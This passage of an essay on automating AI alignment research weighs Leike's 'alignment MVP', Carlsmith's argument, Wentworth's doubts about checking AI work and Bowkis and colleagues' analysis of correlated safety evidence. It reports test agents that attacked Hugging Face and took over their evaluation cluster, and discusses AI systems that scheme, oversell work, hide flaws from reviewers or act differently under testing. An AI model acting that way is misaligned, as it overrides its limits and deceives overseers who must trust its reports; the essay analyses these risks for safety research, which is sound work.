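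Enhancement also takes longer than the proposed halts are likely to last. Plan A's designers want to finish within a decade or two, but the first researchers from edited embryos would start work in about 25 years. Governments would have to keep a halt in place for longer than Plan A's designers consider safe, unless somebody found an enhancement method that works on adults.

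## From doubts about human research to the case for AI-assisted research

Adding researchers, pausing AI development for a long time and enhancing human intelligence are all slow or uncertain, so many people who doubt that human researchers will finish in time want AI systems to do most of the work. There is a good argument for preferring this plan, but it does not show that the plan will probably succeed.

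### From a blog post to company plans

On 29 March 2022, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed an *alignment MVP* on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. MVP stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version of something that is already useful. Leike reasoned that people can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that finding a permanent solution to alignment may be beyond them. He suggested the smaller goal of building an AI aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable ones.

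An alignment MVP would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. Leike found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one, so he imagined people picking the best of a million ideas from a model. The system could work without the open internet, and it would not have to reveal everything it knew. The field was short of skilled people, and an alignment MVP would let organisations turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress.

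OpenAI adopted the idea on a large scale the following year. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence. The company set a four-year deadline and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured. The team planned to have AI systems help judge answers that people find hard to judge, and to search the resulting model automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. It would then test the whole procedure on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Both leaders left OpenAI in May 2024 and the company disbanded the team, but AI companies continued to pursue the plan.

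*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the current version of the plan would work and criticizes it. Developers first build agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents and human researchers then study how to align the next, slightly more capable generation and gather evidence about whether it is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the new generation joins the research on its own successor, and people hand over more of the work each time. This closely resembles the chain of Tokyo policemen that one of Wentworth's commenters proposed.

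Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly". He thinks it is enough to build a model that matches his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself to do the research well. He thought such a system was in sight. By August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described Claude agents that invent and test training methods to reduce measurable faults such as deception.

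OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says this could also be an automated alignment researcher. It admits that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned AI that fully improves itself.

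### Carlsmith's comparison of two paths

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the most careful argument for this kind of plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He compares two paths to an aligned superintelligence. On the humans-only path, people do all the core research. On the other path, they first build an alignment MVP, which he defines more strictly than Leike did in 2022, as AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. His argument has four steps:

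1. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an MVP, and weaker systems that also count should be no harder to make safe.
2. So if people can build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they can also build an alignment MVP.
3. An MVP does alignment research safely and at least as well as people do. So if people could have aligned a superintelligence alone, they can do it with the MVP's help.
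4. People may be able to build an MVP even if they could never have aligned a superintelligence alone, and the MVP may then get them the rest of the way.

Carlsmith also expects the MVP path to be faster, and more likely to succeed with a given amount of time, money and computing power, even if both paths are open.

He used to judge how hard alignment is by imagining the humans-only path, but now thinks that was the wrong question. He is not sure anyone ever planned to follow that path. The classic picture was a "seed AI", short of full superintelligence, that would improve itself repeatedly while preserving its alignment, the situation tiling theorems study. A seed AI that designs its successor is already doing alignment research. He therefore suspects that many critics of automated alignment research object mainly to relying on AI that people have not aligned well enough, rather than to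 AI help itself. Wentworth's final position, that a Godzilla strategy can work if something else does the hard part, fits this description.

The argument is easier to assess in terms of probability. Let $H$ be the event that people can align a superintelligence alone, and $A$ the event that they can do it by way of an MVP. The first three steps say that whenever $H$ is true, $A$ is true too, so

$$P(A) = P(H) + P(A \text{ and not } H).$$

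This makes the MVP path at least as good as the humans-only path whether the chance of $H$ is 90% or 2%, so the comparison does not depend on pessimism about human research. Pessimism lowers the first term and leaves more room for the second, but it is not evidence that the second term is large. If $P(H)$ is 2%, $P(A)$ could be 70% or 2.1%.

### Whether the steps hold

The first step is trivially true in one sense, because an aligned superintelligence would also be an alignment MVP. But anyone who had one would no longer need an MVP, so the argument is useful only if people can build a weaker MVP earlier. A weaker system is probably easier to align, because people can still read and understand what it does, particularly when it works in the researchers' own field. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Leike, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research,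 an AI safety organisation, all expect the hardest problems to come with systems that surpass people.

In a 2022 statement of its alignment approach, quoted on the blog dmm, OpenAI itself warned that models able to speed up alignment research substantially might be no easier to align than artificial general intelligence. The least capable models that could help might then already be too dangerous to use. The first step could still be true, since models that are no easier to align may also be no harder to align, but building an MVP first would lose most of its advantage.

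Carlsmith doubts the related view that nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence lies in building the MVP, because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own. His answer supports the first step but makes more depend on the fourth. If more of the problems appear only above human level, the MVP is easier to build by comparison, but it will have more left to solve once built.

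He also notes that getting AI help is not always efficient. For example, inventing a robot to fold one basket of laundry would take more work than folding it by hand. Building the helper first makes sense if the task is hard to do alone, the helper would make a big difference, and the helper is much easier to build than the task is to do. Alignment clearly meets the first condition, and people who doubt his argument mostly dispute the other two.

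The third step requires an MVP that matches top experts at every part of the research, and companies will probably have a less complete system first. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what alignment is and how to measure it), and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to automate most empirical research first, because that research needs much the same skills as making AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress.

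An AI that can run ten thousand experiments but cannot tell whether they measure the right thing is not an alignment MVP, so the third step does not apply to it. Many of the human-led routes also depend on conceptual judgement. An AI might prove an open conjecture about tiling agents, and a program could check the proof, but someone would still have to decide whether the theorem's assumptions describe a system worth trusting. Carlsmith hopes that large amounts of automated empirical research would make it easier to automate the rest safely, for example by testing ways to detect scheming. This prediction is plausible, but it does not follow from his comparison of the two paths. Cotton-Barratt thinks that anyone who automates conceptual alignment research well has approximately solved alignment. If he is right, building a full MVP is a large part of solving it.

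Carlsmith says the fourth step makes most sense if the MVP is somewhat better than the best human researchers. A system that is only faster does not let researchers solve problems they otherwise couldn't, but it is enough if all they lack is time. One commenter in an online discussion of outsourcing alignment to AI argued that if today's researchers would succeed given a lot more time, they are also reasonably likely to succeed given many roughly human-level AIs. The commenter allowed that this might not hold if future alignment research needs skills so different that today's experts could not assess it, or if the work does not divide easily among many AIs, though faster AIs would help with steps that have to happen in order.

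Given this argument, anyone who opposes AI assistance but thinks that a few decades of human work would be enough needs to explain why AI labour cannot replace those decades. The best explanation is that people have to trust the labour. An alignment MVP is safe by definition, but a laboratory could be wrong to believe that its system is one. That mistake would create a danger that human researchers working alone would not have created. So even if all four steps are correct, a team that pursues an MVP could have a lower chance of success than $P(H)$.

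### Whether a safe MVP comes first

The plan needs AI that can do top-level alignment research before any AI can permanently escape human control. Carlsmith expects that systems capable of causing a loss of control could also do this research, partly because a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. He infers that somebody will probably have a sufficiently capable system for at least some period before a loss of control.

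That period could be very short. It also begins when a system is able to do the research, and people then have to get it to do the research safely. Another commenter in the online discussion warned that AI systems might be better at causing trouble than at alignment. An AI might escape by exploiting software flaws or deceiving people long before it could judge which alignment theory is promising.

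Events in 2026 made this worry more concrete. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computer cluster that was running their evaluation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano argues that the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He says the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Yet OpenAI reported that, in the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents completed. So AI agents could do serious damage before they could reliably do a day's research without help. OpenAI regained control, so the incident does not refute Carlsmith's prediction, but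 it is a reason to doubt that the useful period will be long.

A capable system also has to be willing to help. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming. He considered it plausible that the first systems able to automate alignment research would not scheme either, especially if they arrived soon and resembled those models. Each system might only have to do a limited, short-term task, even if the field has a long-term goal. He has met people who believe that any AI doing serious science would start asking itself what it really wants, and would then turn against humanity. If schemers appear, he hopes researchers can detect and prevent the scheming. His last resort, which he calls "quite scary", is to extract useful research from schemers under heavy safeguards.

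### Whether there is time to use it

Leike acknowledged in his original proposal that experimental alignment research is so similar to ordinary machine-learning research that AI may already be automating machine-learning research by the time it can contribute much to alignment. He expected that automation to happen anyway, so he did not think that work on an alignment MVP would change the overall pace of AI progress. Under OpenAI's plan for 2028, the same automated researcher would advance both deep learning and alignment.

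Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs 30 more years of research and superintelligence needs 10. Solving alignment first would then require a 20-year pause in work on superintelligence. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes three years and superintelligence takes one, so a two-year pause is enough. On these invented numbers, the main benefit of AI labour is that it shortens the pause enough that governments might agree to it.

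The benefit shrinks if AI speeds up capabilities more than alignment. If alignment research became only three times as fast, it would take ten years, and the pause would have to last nine. One critic of Carlsmith sees no reason to expect models to be as useful for safety as for capabilities, and denies that safety research has a feedback loop like the one in which better AI helps build still better AI. Carlsmith agrees that holding back capabilities remains extremely important even after someone has built an MVP, and considers it extremely dangerous to do the alignment work frantically during an explosion in AI capabilities.

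AI companies could also devote a larger share of their AI labour to safety, but by late 2025 none had committed to a specific share for the critical period. In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model for security reasons, the computing power used for that model's reinforcement learning and related experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. According to OpenAI, increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall. A company could direct such freed capacity to alignment research, but without a rule requiring this, it will probably go to whatever work its researchers can still do.

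### What failure would show

The expected success of AI assistance depends on *why* human-led research is going badly. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In the checkable world, people can tell good alignment research from bad, so a large supply of AI research is very useful. In the uncheckable world, mistakes look as convincing as discoveries. The probabilities below are invented:

| | Human-led research succeeds | AI-assisted research succeeds |
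|---|---|---|
| Checkable world | 20% | 70% |
| Uncheckable world | 2% | 3% |
| Average | 11% | 36.5% |

Now suppose that people try human-led research and fail. Failure had a probability of 80% in the checkable world and 98% in the uncheckable one, so the chance that they live in the checkable world falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.98} \approx 45\%.$$

The failure of human research lowered the chance that AI-assisted research would succeed from 36.5% to about $0.45 \times 70\% + 0.55 \times 3\%$, or 33%. AI assistance is still a much better bet than another human-led attempt, which would have only a 10% chance.

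Repeated failures lower the chances further. If five separate human-led attempts fail, and the odds for each attempt stay the same, the chance of the checkable world falls to 27% and the chance that AI-assisted research succeeds falls to 21%. After ten failures, AI-assisted research has an 11% chance of success. Its advantage also shrinks, from 3.3 times the human-led chance at the start to 2.6 times after ten failures.

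A failure is much weaker evidence if the attempt was too small to have much chance in either world. Suppose a handful of researchers had only a 2% chance of success in the checkable world and a 0.2% chance in the uncheckable one. Their failure would lower the chance that AI-assisted research succeeds only from 36.5% to 36.2%. Much of agent foundations is closer to this case, so its slow progress is weak evidence against AI-assisted research.

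Whether AI assistance would help depends on why human research might fail. Lifland's doubts were largely about time, and faster AI researchers could help with that. If human research fails because nobody can recognise a correct answer, faster researchers will mostly produce more answers that nobody can judge. A common objection to outsourcing alignment is that people are too incompetent to know what to look for or to recognise a good idea. A commenter in the online discussion replied that if this is true, human-led research is doomed as well, so the objection is no reason to prefer it, although the commenter did prefer it for other reasons. Leike had made a similar argument in 2022, when he wrote that if people cannot evaluate an alignment proposal even with AI help, they will struggle to adopt a good human proposal too.

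AI research may be harder to check than a colleague's, because researchers usually have some evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, and they may have less evidence of this about an AI. If so, AI-assisted research might have a lower chance of success in the uncheckable world than the 2% for human-led research, and human-led research would then be the better choice there.

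### Three conclusions from similar pessimism

People who agree that human-led research will probably not finish in time recommend three quite different responses.

| Response | Supporters | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to do the research | Lifland, Carlsmith | People can get trustworthy research from AI before it becomes uncontrollable, and have time to use it |
| Halt development | MIRI | Governments can agree on a halt and enforce it for long enough |
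| Deepen human understanding | Wentworth | A small field can find the missing theory in the time available |

Carlsmith reaches his conclusion partly by elimination. He lists four alternatives to automating alignment research: the problem may turn out to be easy, superintelligence may be a long way off, governments may agree on a long pause, or people may use AI to develop brain emulation quickly. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on any of them. Some researchers now take the first possibility more seriously. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. If they are right, the pessimism behind all three responses is mistaken.

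MIRI accepts that human research will be too slow and concludes that nobody should build superintelligence yet. Someone can agree with MIRI and still think that AI-assisted research is more likely to succeed than human-led research. If the checkable world has a probability of only 10%, then by the figures above AI-assisted research has a 9.7% chance of success and human-led research has a 3.8% chance. If failure could be fatal, odds this low are a strong reason not to go ahead with either plan.

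Christiano combines these responses. He leads ARC, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, describes its theoretical work as a backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. But Christiano does not expect theory to remove the danger in time. In his lectures, he puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and says they should probably slow down now. Carlsmith also wants to hold back AI capabilities. He adds that if neither people nor an alignment MVP could align a superintelligence, AI research might still produce evidence that persuades governments to stop.

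Wentworth draws the opposite lesson from slow progress, that people need to understand the problem better before they can safely delegate it. A participant in the online discussion complained that people who want to outsource alignment are usually trying to avoid its hard problems. Another replied that he did alignment research partly to prepare to automate it later, and that he expected human alignment researchers to be central to any such attempt.

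Another commenter saw AI help as a significant part of the reason for optimism, but still gave several reasons for people to do alignment research in advance. Researchers who are good at it will know better what to look for in an AI's work. Some of the research may have to happen in a fixed order, so starting early would let AI labour expand more quickly later. People might also discover early that alignment has no solution, which would give them more time to avoid the most dangerous kinds of AI. The commenter considered this work about as important as getting good research out of early AI systems.

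On the two-world figures, human research may be more useful as preparation for AI assistance than as an alternative to it. If better theory doubled the chance of human-led success in the uncheckable world from 2% to 4%, the average chance of human-led success would rise by one percentage point. If the same theory let people check research in one uncheckable world out of five, the average chance of AI-assisted success would rise from 36.5% to 43.2%. Wentworth would probably dispute the 70% that makes this gain so large, since he expects AI overseers to miss the same problems that people miss. But a theory that let people identify which errors they could catch would be close to what he asked for, an alignment counterpart of a Hamming code.

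## Whether people can check alignment research done by AI

A safe alignment MVP would be of little use to people who could not tell its good research from its bad. Wentworth thinks most plans to delegate alignment would fail for this reason, even if the AI were not scheming. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares the people in charge to a client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. When the expert explains that nobody can draw this, the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

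Wentworth argues that clients who don't understand a problem go wrong at every stage of getting someone else to solve it. They are bad at choosing whom to hire, because it takes some expertise to tell an expert from someone who is confident but incompetent. With an AI, the equivalent choice is which kind of answer to prompt for or reward, and raters can't reinforce expert reasoning about alignment if they don't recognise it.

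Clients also ask the wrong questions. In Wentworth's example, a client asks an early language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model only continues the text the way such a text would usually continue. A colleague with interpretability tools confirms this and reports that the model isn't planning to deceive anyone. The client therefore trusts the answer, and nobody notices that it isn't a forecast of how people will react. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, but he expects real mistakes to be subtler. If the client never notices a failure, trial and error can't correct it.

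Better interfaces would help a little. Wentworth describes pilots who kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever looked just like the flap lever. The accidents stopped after someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. But whoever designs such a fix has to know which mistake to prevent.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth accepts that people will have to delegate some work to AI if little time remains, but he expects their own understanding to be the main limit, for example when they have to tell "slop" from progress. He and David Lorell therefore plan to keep working on foundations until very late. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gave a significant probability to people successfully handing over most alignment work, though he did not expect it to work in most cases.

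### When checking is easier than inventing

The comedy sketch makes delegation look more hopeless than it usually is, since people routinely buy computers they could not build. A reviewer of Wentworth's 2023 essay complained that it hardly engages with the main reason for optimism, that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer added that if this were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at persuading people than someone with a wrong solution.

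Computer scientists have proved versions of the principle that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, made precise the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements someone has supplied. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows that a checker can make an infeasible search feasible. Suppose someone needs a string of 100 zeros and ones, and only one string meets the requirements. Guessing could take $2^{100}$ attempts. If a checker reports whether a partial string can still be completed, 100 questions are enough, because each answer settles one more digit.

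But that checker is always right, and it judges unfinished work. Its counterpart in alignment would be someone who could tell whether a half-finished research programme will lead to a solution, and researchers disagree about which programmes will.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that checking a solution seems generally easier than producing one only because people have in mind problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. A commenter answered that a customer can reject a program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a clearer one.

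Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when the checker has to rule out every possible problem, especially if someone is trying to hide one. He said reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. He added that writing secure software is easier than establishing that a given piece of software is secure. The commenter agreed about software but said that once someone finds a security hole, other people can usually confirm it quickly. Having looked at entries to a contest for harmful code that looks innocent, the commenter thought laypeople could recognise the trick soon after someone pointed it out. An AI that looks for flaws could therefore help people oversee another AI.

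Another participant objected that people deciding whether to run a powerful AI need to know that no serious flaw exists, which is much harder to confirm than a flaw somebody has already named.

A critic that finds nothing does provide some evidence. Suppose 20% of safety arguments contain a serious flaw, and an AI critic finds 90% of those flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in a particular argument, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to

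$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 2.4\%.$$

If the critic shares the author's blind spots and finds only 20% of the flaws, the chance that an argument is flawed falls only to about 17% when the critic finds nothing wrong with it. People therefore need to know how often the critic misses flaws, and they can measure this only on arguments whose flaws they already know.

Checking also has to be more accurate when good ideas are rare. If only one of the million ideas in Leike's proposal is right and reviewers wrongly accept one bad idea in a thousand, they will accept about a thousand wrong ideas along with the right one.

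### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

People can settle an argument about a security hole by attacking the program. Carlsmith sorts research by how well it can be tested like this. In what he calls "number go up" research, people only have to check whether a score improved, such as how accurately a model predicts text or how rarely it cheats. In normal science, the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment supports its interpretation, but further experiments or mathematics can correct the answers. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. His examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where disagreements last much longer than in the sciences.

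The categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test it.

By this standard, much alignment research is normal science, including experiments in which researchers make a model misbehave and study the result. Alignment researchers have better access to their subject than neuroscientists do, since they can inspect every part of a network and rerun experiments quickly. Work on theories of agency, safety cases and strategies for systems that don't exist yet is mostly conceptual.

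Carlsmith wants to automate experimental alignment research first and use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. People can evaluate research by examining it directly or by examining the process that produced it, and they usually do both. For example, a detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems unlikely to have made up so much detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

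Automated researchers could run many experiments on both kinds of evaluation. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the AI's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a debate between AIs helps people find them. To study the process, they could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade, which would help predict how it will do on problems too hard for anyone to grade. A scheming AI could fake good results in such tests, so researchers would also have to detect or prevent scheming.

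Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, much as they might build an AI physicist without first doing much physics themselves. He admits that the safety case for an MVP would still be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science also depends on conceptual insight. The commenter had found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that nerve cells use as signals. Repeating both experiments would probably have produced the same two numbers. The commenter's explanation was that one team had measured something different from what it thought. Carlsmith replied that scientists could probably test such an explanation once someone had proposed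 it. But people also need to know whether an AI has left out an explanation it should have proposed. The commenter said that people can usually confirm an AI's report that a paper is missing a key idea, but not a report that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other industries face the same difficulty. An AI that flatters its users or games its tests is also a poor drug designer, so companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem. But he points out that developers can try again after a failed training run, while they might not get a second chance after a faulty safety case. He adds that companies might automate biology only after they have automated AI research, when their systems are already much more dangerous.

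*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, explains why alignment might stay harder to check than capabilities. Developers who want an AI that makes money can have it trade with pretend money, then trade with real money, and eventually run a company. Each step gives more direct feedback, and the developers can survive a failure. In alignment, the direct experiment is to run a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. Safer substitutes, such as asking reviewers whether the research looks good, may not measure what matters.

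### How sound papers can add up to a wrong verdict

Bowkis and colleagues examine how these difficulties would affect a programme in which each generation of AI helps to certify the next. The programme ends with an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming. Running the agent is justified only if this probability is low and the estimate is calibrated, so that about one in a hundred of the agents given a 1% chance of scheming are scheming. They worry about an assessment that is well supported and confident but wrong, and set aside cases in which the AI sabotages the research or researchers know they have failed.

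Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks don't, but people can judge some of them reliably, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

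Work that looks well defined also depends on such judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret an ambiguous result.

Some problems in alignment research arise whether people or AI do it. Researchers can't safely test an advanced AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of models deliberately made misaligned. They then have to judge how much these results indicate about how an advanced AI would behave. They also have to decide which research directions are worth pursuing and how to combine results that depend on the same methods and assumptions.

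To show how combining results can go wrong, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Scheming would look very unlikely if the papers were independent, but all ten might rely on the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave.

Invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers. If the theory is right, 90% of honest agents pass each test, compared with 30% of schemers, so each pass multiplies the odds that the agent is honest by three. Ten independent passes multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and the chance of scheming falls to about one in 236,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case schemers pass as often as honest agents. The ten passes then multiply the odds by only

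$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10}} \approx 10,$$

and the chance of scheming is about 2.4%, or one in 41.

More papers of the same kind would hardly help, because the first four already multiply the odds by nine and the factor cannot exceed ten however many are added. But if someone tested the shared theory and cut the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 1%, the factor would rise to about 100, and the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.25%.

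Real correlations may be harder to find, because a group of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them do. For example, if you toss two coins and record whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Correlations can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. A commenter on the summary by Bowkis and colleagues compared the problem to the pricing of complex credit products before 2008. Analysts had estimated correlations from a period in which house prices only rose, so each model was reasonable given its data, but together they were catastrophically wrong.

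### What may be worse in AI research

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have further faults that make errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 results are flawed, and reviewers catch 90 of them. If training eliminates the kinds of flaw they catch, ten flawed results remain. If training also rewards the AI for replacing visible flaws with hidden ones, more than ten remain. In both cases, the reviewers find nothing wrong.

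An AI might also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. For example, an agent could give the file for a scheming test a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might catch that, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the model could identify the test from details that nobody would think to check.

Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so their errors are likely to be more alike than those of human researchers. The copies can also produce more papers than people have time to read carefully. Once AI systems both design and optimise the measures of success, a flaw in one measure affects all the research that relies on it. Research on superintelligence may eventually depend on arguments that no person can follow.

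Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect these differences but do not measure them. The worry about approval is well founded, since current models already oversell unfinished work. The worry about correlation is a matter of degree, because human alignment researchers also share teachers and assumptions. A laboratory could use models from several developers, but those models learn from much the same text. Arguments that nobody can follow are mainly a problem for the later stages of automation.

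A second commenter on their summary expects false confidence to be the smaller problem. People will know that some AI research is bad without knowing which, so they will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds no more than thousands of human ones would, and the main harm would be lost productivity. This is plausible, but discounting each paper separately doesn't correct for an assumption the papers share. In the ten-paper example, a cautious reader might multiply the odds by 1.5 for each pass instead of by three. Ten passes would still multiply the odds by 58, nearly six times as much as they should.

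Another reply came from an engineer who tests physical machines controlled by AI. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests have covered, which replaces part of one large judgement with a count. The engineer admitted that this method does not show whether a test is relevant to alignment or how to combine correlated results. It also doesn't solve the problem of systems that behave differently because someone is testing them.

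### Two remedies and their open problems

Since human grades are unreliable on the tasks that matter most, Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to train an AI to do them well.

One way to train an AI for a task that people can't grade is to train it on a related task that they can grade and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, developers might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design a test that reveals whether a new model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI may learn the wrong lesson. Developers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over without grading the task they couldn't grade. A good theory of how training generalises would let them predict whether it will, but they don't have one. Some people cite AI's skill at writing as evidence that training on checkable tasks also improves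 performance on fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing fairly well, so developers can train for it directly.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses methods such as debate and amplification to break a hard question into easier ones. Some of these would still require difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different one. Scalable oversight can still help if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but nobody knows whether they do in alignment research. Combining the parts is also a problem. Debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions in which one faulty step defeats the argument, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates that depend on each other, which existing methods don't handle well.

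Researchers can study both remedies now. They could choose tasks that experts can grade but other people can't, and measure how much each method of oversight helps the non-experts. They could also give an AI the notes from a research project completed after its training data ends, and compare the AI's next steps with what the researchers did. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second AI would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies, and its success would show how much of the original information the studies contain.

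### Human-led research as an input

Wentworth advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment to learn more about it themselves, particularly about how to align systems much smarter than people. He doesn't expect anyone to become a true expert soon, but he thinks partial knowledge helps because someone who understands a little more will catch a few more mistakes.

If checking is the main limit, human-led research would support the AI-assisted route as well as compete with it for money and staff. Interpretability might reveal whether an AI is trying to produce good research, which Carlsmith says would be strong evidence even when nobody can judge the research. Learning theory might predict which skills carry over from training. Theories of agency could help people test the assumptions that many AI-written papers share, and in the ten-paper example one such test was more useful than any number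 of extra papers. None of these fields can yet do these things reliably for advanced AI.

A commenter on Wentworth's 2023 essay objected that people who can't check an AI's alignment research can't succeed at it on their own either. Wentworth agreed that this is true at any given moment, but said that people get better at checking as they learn. The commenter then suggested that people could already check some proposed methods of checking. Wentworth compared this to the client in the sketch hiring somebody to verify the lines for her, when she needs to draw a few herself.

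Whoever makes the decision also needs this understanding. A commenter on the AI Security Institute note warned that heads of government and chief executives may not be able to follow the case for safety. They might have to rely on experts, as American army officers relied on physicists' calculations about whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

The case for human-led work as an input to AI-assisted alignment would fail if studying theory did not make people better at checking AI's research. Researchers could test this by planting errors in AI-written alignment papers and seeing whether specialists in agent foundations or interpretability catch more of them than ordinary machine-learning researchers do. If the specialists did no better, their research might still be valuable as an independent route to alignment, but it would do little for the AI-assisted route.

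It would also fail if AI could make human expertise unnecessary. If non-experts, with the help of AI debates, kept reaching the right verdict on results hidden from them, even as the problems got harder, they would need little theory of their own. The same would be true if training AI on tasks people can reliably grade gave it good judgement on tasks they can't. Carlsmith's plan is partly a bet that automated experiments will find such methods.

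At the other extreme, checking might require so much understanding that anyone who had it could have solved alignment without AI. AI would then save labour, but people would still have to do the hard part. Human-led research is most useful for checking AI's work if people can learn enough to reject bad solutions long before they can find a good one. This is common in mathematics, where a student can find the mistake in an attempted proof of a theorem she could never have proved herself. One small example in alignment is that researchers know why utility indifference fails, although nobody has solved the shutdown problem.

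## What automated alignment research has achieved so far

In 2026, several teams gave AI agents research problems, some of them in alignment, and compared the results with human work. The agents did very well when a program could score every attempt, but poorly when experts had to judge what the work was worth.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong training imitates the situation of people supervising a system smarter than themselves. A small model plays the part of the people and supplies the labels, some of them wrong, on which a larger model trains. Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

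$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}.$$

The weak baseline is the small model's own accuracy, and the strong ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the small model answers 60% of test questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. If the larger model reaches 65% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so the PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 1 means the larger model did as well as it does with correct labels, and a negative PGR means it did worse than the small model.

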